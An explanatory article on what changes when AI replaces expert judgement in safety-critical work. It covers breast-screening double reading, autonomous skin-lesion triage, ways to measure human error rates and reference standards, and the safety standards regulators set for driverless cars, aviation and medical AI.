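# Replacing Expert Judgement with AI in Safety-Critical Work: Setting the Standard, Testing It and Handling Disagreement

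## What changes when an AI output replaces an expert's judgement

In several kinds of safety-critical work, software trained on examples now makes judgements that trained people used to make. A hospital may use it to check mammograms for possible cancer, an aviation company to spot other aircraft, and a carmaker to recognise pedestrians. Other people and machines then act on the software's output, and whether anyone is harmed depends on those actions. Before replacing an expert, an organisation therefore needs to know both how accurate the software is and what the expert did for those who relied on the judgement.

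### Double reading in breast screening

The NHS in England invites women from 50 up to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Its guidance for the people who interpret the images, *Breast screening*, requires two readers to look at every case. Each reader, a radiologist or specially trained radiographer, gives an opinion on whether to recall the woman for further tests or send her a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, to keep the number of recalls down.

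A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for more X-rays, ultrasound, a physical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. The NHS document *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* warns that recall causes significant anxiety.

Two readers find more cancers than one, but they double the labour on images that are nearly all normal (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts Britain's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%. The extra labour and the shortage explain the interest in giving one of the two readings to an AI.

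In that arrangement the AI is a component, meaning that it produces one output within a larger workflow. Arbitration, the recall letter and the biopsy are downstream decisions, meaning later choices that rely on that output. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader or component performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

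An AI component usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which it flags a case. This threshold is called the operating point. In breast screening, a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, compares recall rates with and without AI in six studies. Recalls fell by a fifth in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review tentatively attributes the difference to where each programme set its threshold and how it arbitrated disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

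Prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the condition, also affects the results. English screening found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). True prevalence is somewhat higher because screening misses some cancers, but women without cancer still outnumber those with it by about a hundred to one. A small change in specificity therefore changes the results of many women without cancer.

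### Advising, replacing one of several, deciding alone

"AI-supported screening" covers several different arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) groups studies by whether the AI acts as an independent second reader, sorts cases beforehand, or shows its findings while a radiologist reads. For safety, it is more useful to group them by which person no longer examines the images.

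When an AI only advises, experts still examine every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines such a system at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use it. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it displayed an alert with the worrying region marked, but only after the radiologist had recorded the examination as normal.

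Two radiologists still read every woman's images, so no human check is formally removed, but the checks may become less thorough. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Part of that gap probably reflects easier images, and the researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI. The value of the human reading is clearer, because radiologists found 20 cancers by following up some of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal. The alerts also helped, as 204 women received a cancer diagnosis after a radiologist accepted an alert on images that he or she had first judged normal.

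At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, AI replaces one of two radiologists, which removes the second independent human reading. If the remaining radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, no other person sees the images. The hospital first tested this arrangement on 55,581 women. One radiologist with AI found 261 cancers with 1,556 recalls, while two radiologists found 250 with 1,629 recalls. Nicholls reports these results in *One AI, one radiologist*, from a talk by the department's head physician, Karin Dembrower.

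The system went into routine use in June 2023. Dembrower reports that the recall rate has since fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%. These figures compare one department's results with its own earlier results, so other changes may have contributed. Lunit, the software's developer, helped to pay for the trial, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023), which also quotes one of the researchers as insisting on software tested with the same type of mammography equipment.

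Skin cancer diagnosis provides an example of an AI deciding without an expert. When a family doctor in England urgently refers a patient with a suspicious mole, staff at some hospitals photograph it using a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM, an AI made by Skin Analytics, then labels the image. If the label is pre-cancer or cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with a letter of advice, as NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains. West Middlesex University Hospital began discharging these patients without a dermatologist's input in July 2025, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). Dermatologists there no longer check the lesions labelled benign, which would include any cancers DERM missed.

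By May 2026 DERM was running in Bradford and 25 other NHS trusts, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). Not all of them use it autonomously. NHS England advises new sites to consider having a clinician do a second read at first, and recommends a second read throughout the three-year evaluation period for patients with black or brown skin. Autonomous reading is also coming to mammography. Vara, the company behind the German software, has announced European certification for reporting clearly normal images without a radiologist.

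Evaluations that kept the dermatologist's second read show what it contributed. In one, from NIHR ARC KSS, a research collaboration in south-east England, second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the discharges that DERM proposed. These included seven cancers, mostly of a low-risk type, or roughly one for every 300 proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 41% of the overturned cases, so the second read was cautious, and it took up a lot of specialist time. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by the body that advises the NHS on new technology, cites an estimate that a professional's review would raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%.

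### What the expert did besides giving an answer

The stated output of a mammogram reader is an opinion about recall. Anyone who does the job also does several other things, most of which appear in the NHS guidance as ordinary duties:

- Readers reject images too poor to judge, and the woman comes back for another X-ray. The NHS calls this a technical recall.
- They check that the paperwork, the screening database and the image display all show the same woman.
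- They decide whether to send for earlier mammograms held elsewhere, and they weigh any symptom that the woman mentioned. A lump or a bloody discharge can justify recall even when the mammogram looks normal, and the final responsibility for that lies with the image readers.
- They ask colleagues. The arbitration panel is the formal version.
- They put off deciding. "Awaiting previous mammograms" is one of the recognised outcomes of a reading.

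Clinical experts told NICE that a dermatologist who sees the patient in person can examine the whole body and find lesions nobody had asked about, though they conceded that services are currently too stretched for this. A dermatologist would also normally identify harmless conditions outside the fixed set of labels used by the AI tool DERM.

Suppose a developer receives a specification that covers only the output. Given four mammogram images, the software must return "recall" or "no recall" and agree with the reference standard (what counts as the right answer, here a biopsy result or the woman's later history) at least as often as a human reader does. Software that meets this specification can return an answer for every set of four images, including images that are blurred or filed under the wrong name. If the name is wrong, the answer may be correct for the woman in the images but wrong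 for the woman who receives the letter. The test may not expose either fault if the people who assembled it have already removed the unusable images and matched the rest to the right patients.

The study by Warren and colleagues shows how this happens even in careful work. They excluded 4,354 of 50,000 women (8.7%) because the case had ended in a technical recall, the woman had implants, or there were not exactly four images. The software is not meant for such cases, and the researchers state that two human readers would still have to read them. But a technical recall is recorded only after a reader has looked at the image and rejected it. In a live clinic, a person or other software has to make that check before the AI's answer can be relied on. The AI also does not use earlier mammograms.

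Some of the lost duties are clerical and easy to overlook. The NHS guidance makes the second reader responsible for sorting a finished batch by outcome, so that the office sends each woman the right result. If an AI replaces the second reader, nobody is responsible for this sorting until the service reassigns it.

*Safe AI* (2022), a paper on how to argue that AI systems are safe, calls the general problem a "semantic gap", meaning a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. One cause it lists is handing over decisions that would otherwise call on human intuition or ethical judgement. In breast screening, much of the gap has a more mundane cause. The duties are written down in plain English, but as duties of a person, and a developer whose only target is to match the reader's opinion has little reason to look for them.

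A service can give these functions to somebody else. At West Middlesex, staff confirm the patient's medical history at the photography appointment, before DERM assesses anything. Leaving a function out also does not always reduce accuracy. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study in which giving an AI the earlier scans made no significant difference to how well it separated women with cancer from women without. But somebody has to check this for each function, and nobody has a reason to do so if the specification covers only the output.

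### The same number of cancers, a different workload

The following example uses invented round figures to show how much can change when an AI matches an expert on only one measure. Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 80 have cancer and 9,920 do not. A human reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%. The AI that replaces the reader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 93%. For simplicity, every flagged woman goes straight to the clinic.

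| | Human reader | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 68 | 68 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 12 |
| Healthy women recalled | about 397 | about 694 |
| All women recalled | about 465 | about 762 |
| Recalled women who have cancer | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 11 |

The two find and miss the same number of cancers. But the clinic sees nearly 300 more women, an increase of more than 60%, and none of the extra women has cancer. Unless the clinic hires more staff, the 68 women who do have cancer will wait longer for their biopsies. A single accuracy figure would not show this, because software that never recalled anyone would be correct for 99.2% of these women. In a programme with arbitration, the panel would stop many of the extra recalls, as it did in the NHS study by Warren and colleagues, but the arbitrators would have more work.

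The gap in specificity is wider here than in the best recent data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms. Specificity was 95.2% for the first human reader and 94.3% for the AI, which also had higher sensitivity. At those rates, the AI would recall about 90 more of the 9,920 healthy women than the human reader would.

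The 68 cancers may also be in a different set of women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* worked out what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of two radiologists. The programme would have detected 10 cancers that only the AI had flagged and missed four or five that the replaced radiologist had caught. That is a net improvement, but it changes which cancers are missed, and staff later in the process may have learned to watch for the kind that were missed before.

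An AI system can match the expert on a test set and still leave the workflow less reliable than before. The test compares answers at one decision threshold, on cases that someone has already judged suitable, and it leaves out the reader's other duties and the clinic's capacity. The system's accuracy on the test set also may not carry over to live use. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 live NHS sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

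## Measuring the human performance to be replaced

Anyone who wants software to match an expert first needs to know how often the expert is right. A licence or job title shows that someone is qualified, but not how often they make mistakes. The measured error rate also depends heavily on the method used to measure it.

### From the job to a number

The measurement takes six steps.

1. Define the task as people practise it, since the official version may describe something else. Clinicians who write marking criteria for AI tests keep fairly close to medical guidelines, according to *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026). Large studies find that clinicians at work follow them only 55% to 60% of the time.
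2. Choose experts who do the job now, and describe them. Warren and colleagues used 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, all accredited by the NHS programme, who had 3 to 36 years of experience and read 2,300 to 15,000 examinations a year.
3. Give the experts the time and information that they have at work.
4. Collect several judgements on each case, and show some cases to the same expert twice.
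5. Score the judgements against a reference standard fixed in advance.
6. Report the spread between experts as well as the average.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that tests of general AI ability give people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. That rule can mislead when the aim is to replace an expert. Mammogram readers normally compare the new images with earlier ones, which Google's software does not use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, but only 5.5% of all women. The software's rates were 7.1% and 6.5%. The two groups differ in other ways too, but hiding the earlier mammograms to equalise conditions would probably make the readers perform worse in the test than they do at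 work.

That study took its human judgements from NHS records, mostly from 2015 and 2016, so the readers had worked under real conditions, but nobody could ask the same reader for a second judgement. The researchers chose the first reader as their main comparator because that reader comes closest to a typical human reader. At four of the five screening services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the two opinions were not independent.

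Recall rates also varied between the services, from 3.2% to 4.9%, so software that matched the average would still change practice at most of them.

### Choosing what counts as right

The reference standard can be a panel's opinion, a definitive test or a later outcome. A panel is the easiest to arrange, because experts can give an opinion on any case. But the standard then contains their mistakes, and experts who must choose one label can't record their doubts. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) gives the example of a popular data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and nobody can now tell which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. Asking a senior colleague to settle disagreements does not remove the problem, since another colleague might have settled them differently.

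A definitive test such as a biopsy is more reliable, but doctors usually order one only when somebody suspects disease. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, includes a study in which 46% of the patients had no biopsy and the researchers presumed them healthy. Any cancer among those patients would count in favour of a reader who missed it and against a reader who flagged it.

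Waiting to see who falls ill reveals many of the missed cases, but it takes months or years. Studies differ in how long they wait. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography software, compares six studies that report error rates. Two counted only the cancers that screening had found, and four also counted cancers that appeared over the next 12 or 24 months.

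### One system, two sensitivities

In the evaluation of Google's software, the measured sensitivity depended heavily on which cancers the researchers counted. It was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the screening itself, and 54.1% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. That period covers the three years until the next screening, plus three months for late appointments.

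| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the software at the original screening | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening (interval cancers) | 336 | about 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | about 198 | 25.1% |
| All within 39 months | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

The longer follow-up added 1,125 cancers that the original screening had not found, and the software had flagged a quarter of them. The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of the cancers on the full list, or about 874.

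The short list cannot support a fair comparison with double reading. It includes a cancer only if the human readers recalled the woman, so two readers with arbitration score 100% by definition and the software can at most match them. A service that looked only at the 91.3% could conclude that the software was worse than its staff, even though the same software found about 200 more cancers than the first reader over 39 months.

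The long list is also flawed, because it includes some later cancers that were not visible on the screening images. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they saw signs of cancer in only 37. Nobody could score 100% on such a list, so a sensitivity of 54.1% means little unless it is compared with another reader's score on the same women.

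Some of the software's successes may also be lucky. It picked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, and the precise lesion in 58%. If it marks the wrong spot, the clinic may not find the cancer. The study could not check the human readers in the same way because they had not marked locations digitally.

Another bias understates the software's accuracy. When human readers recalled a woman, a biopsy could confirm a cancer within weeks, but nobody investigated women flagged only by the software. If one of them had a slow-growing cancer that stayed hidden throughout the follow-up, the software's flag counted as a false alarm. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes this problem and adds an analysis of cancers diagnosed up to seven years after screening.

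### Why agreement with experts cannot prove superiority

The short list of cancers is one example of a more general mistake, scoring an AI against the people it is meant to replace. Suppose a panel labels 100 X-rays and gets five wrong. Software that labels all 100 correctly scores 95, because it differs from the panel on five, while software that copies every panel label, including the mistakes, scores 100. The score alone doesn't show whether an AI that disagrees with the experts is correcting their errors or making its own.

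*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* calculates accuracy under two opposing assumptions for about 5,100 items on which two clinicians and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had each answered yes or no. If the clinicians were right wherever the model differed from them, they were 87.6% accurate and GPT-4.1 was 66.2% accurate. The clinicians cannot reach 100% because they sometimes contradicted each other. If the model was always right, the clinicians were 78.5% accurate. The recorded answers are equally consistent with both assumptions, so only outside evidence, such as patient outcomes, could distinguish between them.

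### How far experts disagree

When most cases are normal, two experts can agree nearly all the time and still differ on the cases that matter. In this invented example, two readers each recall 40 of 1,000 women:

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 20 | 20 |
| First reader does not | 20 | 940 |

They agree on 960 women, or 96%. But two readers who each recalled 4% of women at random would agree on 92.3% (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 0.48. A kappa of 0 means the readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

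*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI had flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts to decide which flags were meaningful, but their agreement was only slight to fair (conventionally, a kappa of 0.4 or less). The AI's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgements counted as correct.

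Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, measured how disagreement among experts affects comparisons between people and AI. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, took the majority opinion as the reference standard and scored three other radiologists against it. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. That is close to the 60% expected if each of the three had a three-in-five chance of siding with the majority.

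The disputed cases also hid the weaknesses of the AI models. One task, spotting medical devices, was scored by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 and led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 0.22. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Otherwise, a test set with many disputed cases can make a weak system appear as good as an expert.

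Part of the variation lies within each expert. A radiologist may read the same image differently in March and in June. To measure this, a test can slip old cases into a later batch under new numbers and compute kappa between her two sets of answers. If she contradicts herself on 5% of cases, an AI that differs from her on 5% disagrees with her no more often than she disagrees with herself. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for nuclear safety analysts, warns that people's performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. A human baseline can also go out of date as habits change over the years. By 2023, readers in Google's study had higher specificity than readers in the 2016 data.

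Disagreement also limits how accurate the experts can be, and Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use this limit in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* to look for a way around the problem of scoring an AI against people. If two experts are each right 90% of the time, and each is at least as likely as usual to be right when the other is, both are right on at least 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), so they agree at least that often. Under the same assumption, two equally accurate experts who agree on only 81% of cases can be at most 90% accurate. Xu and colleagues also prove that an AI's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the experts' combined label. An AI that matched the label on 93% of cases would therefore be more accurate than the average expert, whose accuracy is at most 90%.

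The second proof assumes that, where the experts' label is wrong, the AI gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, this means being right on more than half of the experts' mistakes. This condition may well fail in safety-critical work. Google's software flagged only a quarter of the cancers that screening had missed, so the condition does not hold for them.

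### Estimating errors too rare to count

Some errors are too rare or too dangerous for anyone to collect in a test. Nuclear engineers estimate their probability with human reliability analysis, and analysts in air traffic control use methods of similar design. SPAR-H, a version created for the US nuclear regulator, starts from two nominal error rates. One is 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which covers any thinking or deciding, and the other is 1 in 1,000 for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies each rate by factors for eight conditions. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list them all, including these for time, stress and training:

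| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| Extra time | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| Little experience or training | × 10 | × 3 |
| Much experience or training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

Suppose an inexperienced operator must work out why an alarm has sounded and then close a valve, under high stress and with barely enough time for the diagnosis. The diagnosis has a base error probability of 0.01, and the multipliers are 10 for inexperience, 2 for stress and 10 for time, or 200 in total. Multiplying 0.01 by 200 gives 2, which cannot be a probability. For such cases the method divides the result by 1 + 0.01 × (200 − 1), or 2.99, giving 0.67. The operator has enough time for the action itself, so its error probability is 0.001 × 2 × 3 = 0.006. The total chance of failure is about 67%, compared with about 1.1%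 for an experienced operator with normal time and the same stress.

These figures depend on how the analyst reads the situation. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one cause twice. If the inexperienced operator is stressed only because time is short, the analyst drops the stress factor and the estimate falls from 67% to about 50%. They also suggest never setting the probability of a single error below 1 in 100,000. At probabilities near one in a million, other unlikely events start to matter. For example, a man in his forties has roughly that chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour.

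There is little evidence that such estimates match real error rates. Boring and Blackman traced many of the multipliers to a handbook from 1983, and others to expert judgement. The multipliers that reward good conditions have no direct link to data. According to Boring and Blackman, it is still unclear whether the factors multiply when several conditions occur together. Different methods can also give quite different estimates. For diagnosis under extreme stress, the chance of error is 25% in the handbook and 5% in SPAR-H. The regulator has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for similar adjustments in a newer method.

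An estimate of this kind is therefore a poor target for an AI to beat. It is more useful as a list of conditions to include when measuring people, such as time pressure and inexperience. The newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also helps show how much of a job would remain for people. It divides human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Image-recognition software may take over only detection.

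### Weak baselines in published comparisons

Many comparisons of AI with people include very few people. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, found between 2 and 18 readers per data set, with a median of 5.5. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI understands industrial machines, compares its models with one expert on 60 items.

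The average score of a small group of experts is very uncertain. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a comparison in which five doctors averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If that is the spread between the doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 50% to 82%. An AI that scored 75% on the same questions could be better or worse than the average doctor of this kind.

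"Expert" is often used loosely as well. Seven of the studies in the 2025 radiology review included trainees or students. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* summarises a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models performed about as well as non-expert doctors but 15.8 percentage points worse than experts. Those models are now old, but whether a newer model counts as "better than doctors" could still depend on which group it is compared with.

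McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, criticise AI developers for sometimes reporting scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Under their standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state who the people were, how the testers recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the AI's. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives much of this detail, though its baseline is small. Five specialists and three second-year residents worked in one room in Warsaw for about six hours, with an independent observer present.

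Even with good experts, the choice of statistic can raise or lower the human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research skill, uses the best result from at least two experts on each task. If each of two experts independently succeeds on 60% of tasks, at least one of them succeeds on 84%. The puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 has a human baseline of 100%, but this means only that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* doubts that any one person could solve them all. Baselines like these understate how well an AI performs compared with a typical person.

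Unequal conditions more often favour the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a Microsoft system that diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, and the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to such tests because the doctors only read a written summary, after another clinician has done a large part of the work by examining the patient and deciding what to write down. Margondai and colleagues add that most of the headline results come from the companies that made the systems.

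Few studies have yet compared AI with human readers in live clinical work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, included 21 studies, of which one was a randomised trial and two more were prospective. It excluded 24 reports because they did not compare the software with a human reader.

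## Deciding how good the AI has to be

Even after human error rates have been measured, someone has to choose which human result the software will be judged against. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in southern Denmark, the first reader of a mammogram found 64% of cancers, while the whole team, with a second reader and arbitration, found 74%. A developer could promise to match "human performance" and mean either figure. The choice has to be made before the test, because the same product may pass against one figure and fail against the other.

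### Whom the AI has to match

Britain has argued for years about how safe driverless cars must be. Its Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but agreed on little else.

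The average practitioner is the easiest of these to measure, and an AI that beats the average will reduce total harm if it replaces practitioners at random, but the replacement may not be random. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers have one crash per million miles, and that the other 10, who drive drunk or look at their phones, have ten. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.9. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles has 21% fewer crashes than that average but 50% more than most drivers. If everybody switches, crashes fall by 21%. If only the careful drivers switch, the average rises to 2.35, which is 24% more crashes than before.

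Comparing the AI with a careful and competent practitioner excludes drunk and distracted people from the benchmark. British law already holds human drivers to this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest, so somebody has to define what a careful and competent driver is. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a method for lane-keeping systems that defines this driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A 2021 UN rule on automated motorway driving uses mathematical models of a driver instead. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two models that divide certain motorway events into preventable and unpreventable crashes. The automated system has to avoid the preventable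 ones.

Such a model can leave out part of what careful drivers do. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This comparison appears to cover only reactions from the moment the child came into view. A careful driver who saw other children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down. The federal investigation covers how the taxis are meant to behave around schools.

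Requiring the AI to match the best expert suits work that already goes to a specialist. If the most experienced radiologist would have read a patient's scan, the patient is worse off with software that only matches that radiologist's colleagues. For other work, the requirement is hard to defend. The top score in a small group is partly luck, and a hospital could reject software that is better than most of its radiologists while those radiologists continue to read scans.

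Where people check each other's work, the comparison that matters to patients or passengers is between the existing team, including its checks, and the new team that includes the AI. In Denmark, software that matched the first reader but replaced the whole team would have found 208 fewer of the 2,041 cancers than the team did. This standard is harder to test than the others because researchers must observe or assume how the remaining people would act on the AI's output.

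An absolute limit sets a maximum rate of harm, such as one death in so many million hours, regardless of how well people do the job. It can apply to jobs that no human has done, and it does not carry over a human failure rate that the public would reject in a machine. But a limit far below the human rate can exclude software that would save lives, and a very low limit takes an enormous amount of evidence to confirm. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target for driverless cars and left it out of its draft. Small trials would not produce enough data to show whether a car had met the target, risk varies between types of road, and collision figures are available only after the minister has authorised the vehicle.

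The last candidate is to require the AI to perform better than people. Medical trials often do the opposite and allow a small shortfall, called a non-inferiority margin. Requiring an improvement allows for measurement error and for the risk that one program installed everywhere can repeat an error everywhere. It may also win public support. The department cites a survey report by DG Cities, which found that safety above the careful and competent level could raise acceptance significantly. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined such a level or could measure it.

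### The threshold is part of the standard

Each of these standards is incomplete until someone sets the operating point at which the AI has to meet it. For example, the software in the Danish study, Transpara, scores each examination from 0 to 10 but comes with no threshold for recall, because its maker intended it as an aid to radiologists. The researchers therefore chose two thresholds. The software matched the first readers' sensitivity at 9.57 and their specificity at 9.71.

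They then worked out what would have happened in 257,671 past examinations if the software had replaced the first reader, keeping the recorded decisions of the second readers and arbitrators:

| | Two readers with arbitration | AI matched on sensitivity | AI matched on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 2,041 | 1,509 | 1,555 | 1,522 |
| Women recalled | 6,861 | 8,569 (up 24.9%) | no significant change |
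| Cases sent to arbitration | 7,434 | 13,265 (up 78.4%) | 10,275 (up 38.2%) |

At the lower threshold, the programme would have found 46 more cancers and recalled 1,708 more women, or about 37 extra recalls for each extra cancer. At the higher threshold, it would have found 13 more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. At both thresholds, it would have saved the first reader's time but used some of it for arbitration, which in Denmark is done by the most experienced radiologists. The researchers concluded that only the higher threshold would reliably reduce the workload.

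The software did less well in a direct comparison with the first reader alone. Setting its threshold to match the reader's sensitivity led to 48% more recalls. When the threshold was set to match the reader's specificity, sensitivity fell from 63.7% to 58.6%. A supplier could truthfully advertise either match, but the software did not equal the reader on both measures at either threshold.

These figures are estimates of how a live service would perform. Many of the extra arbitrations never took place, so the researchers simulated an arbitrator as accurate as the real ones. Real arbitrators may respond differently to a case that only software has flagged. The researchers also chose the thresholds and scored the software on the same examinations, all from one make of X-ray machine. Another clinic that used the 9.57 threshold would probably not get the same balance.

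A usable standard for this job would therefore set a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity at one fixed threshold, and limit recalls and arbitrations to a number the service can handle. It would also specify who may change the threshold later, since a small change can undo the match.

### What regulators require in late 2026

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In judging this, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the statement to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that make roads safer. The draft statement that the Department for Transport published in June 2026 sets the safety of careful and competent drivers as the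 minimum. It explains this standard through ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

The UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted global rules for automated driving in the same month. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The evidence comes mainly from a safety case (a structured argument backed by data), an audited safety management system and monitoring on the road, and less from fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the same site, would have each manufacturer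 explain how it defines the competent and careful driver, and would not presume that any method is better than another. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard by comparing their cars with quite different imaginary drivers. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while the British department expected the UN regulation to take effect in early 2027.

European aviation guidance on machine learning bases its standard on the consequences of failure rather than on human performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to show that a system containing machine learning meets the same safety objectives as other aircraft systems. These objectives get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. For a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally take to mean a probability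 of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

In the United States, manufacturers usually compare a new medical AI with an older product. Most such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Equivalence does not by itself show that the device is as good as a radiologist. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

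The FDA may move closer to comparing devices built on generative AI with humans. In August it issued a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) outlining a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Devices would face more scrutiny if they were more autonomous or their output was more clinically important. The paper sets no requirements for now, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

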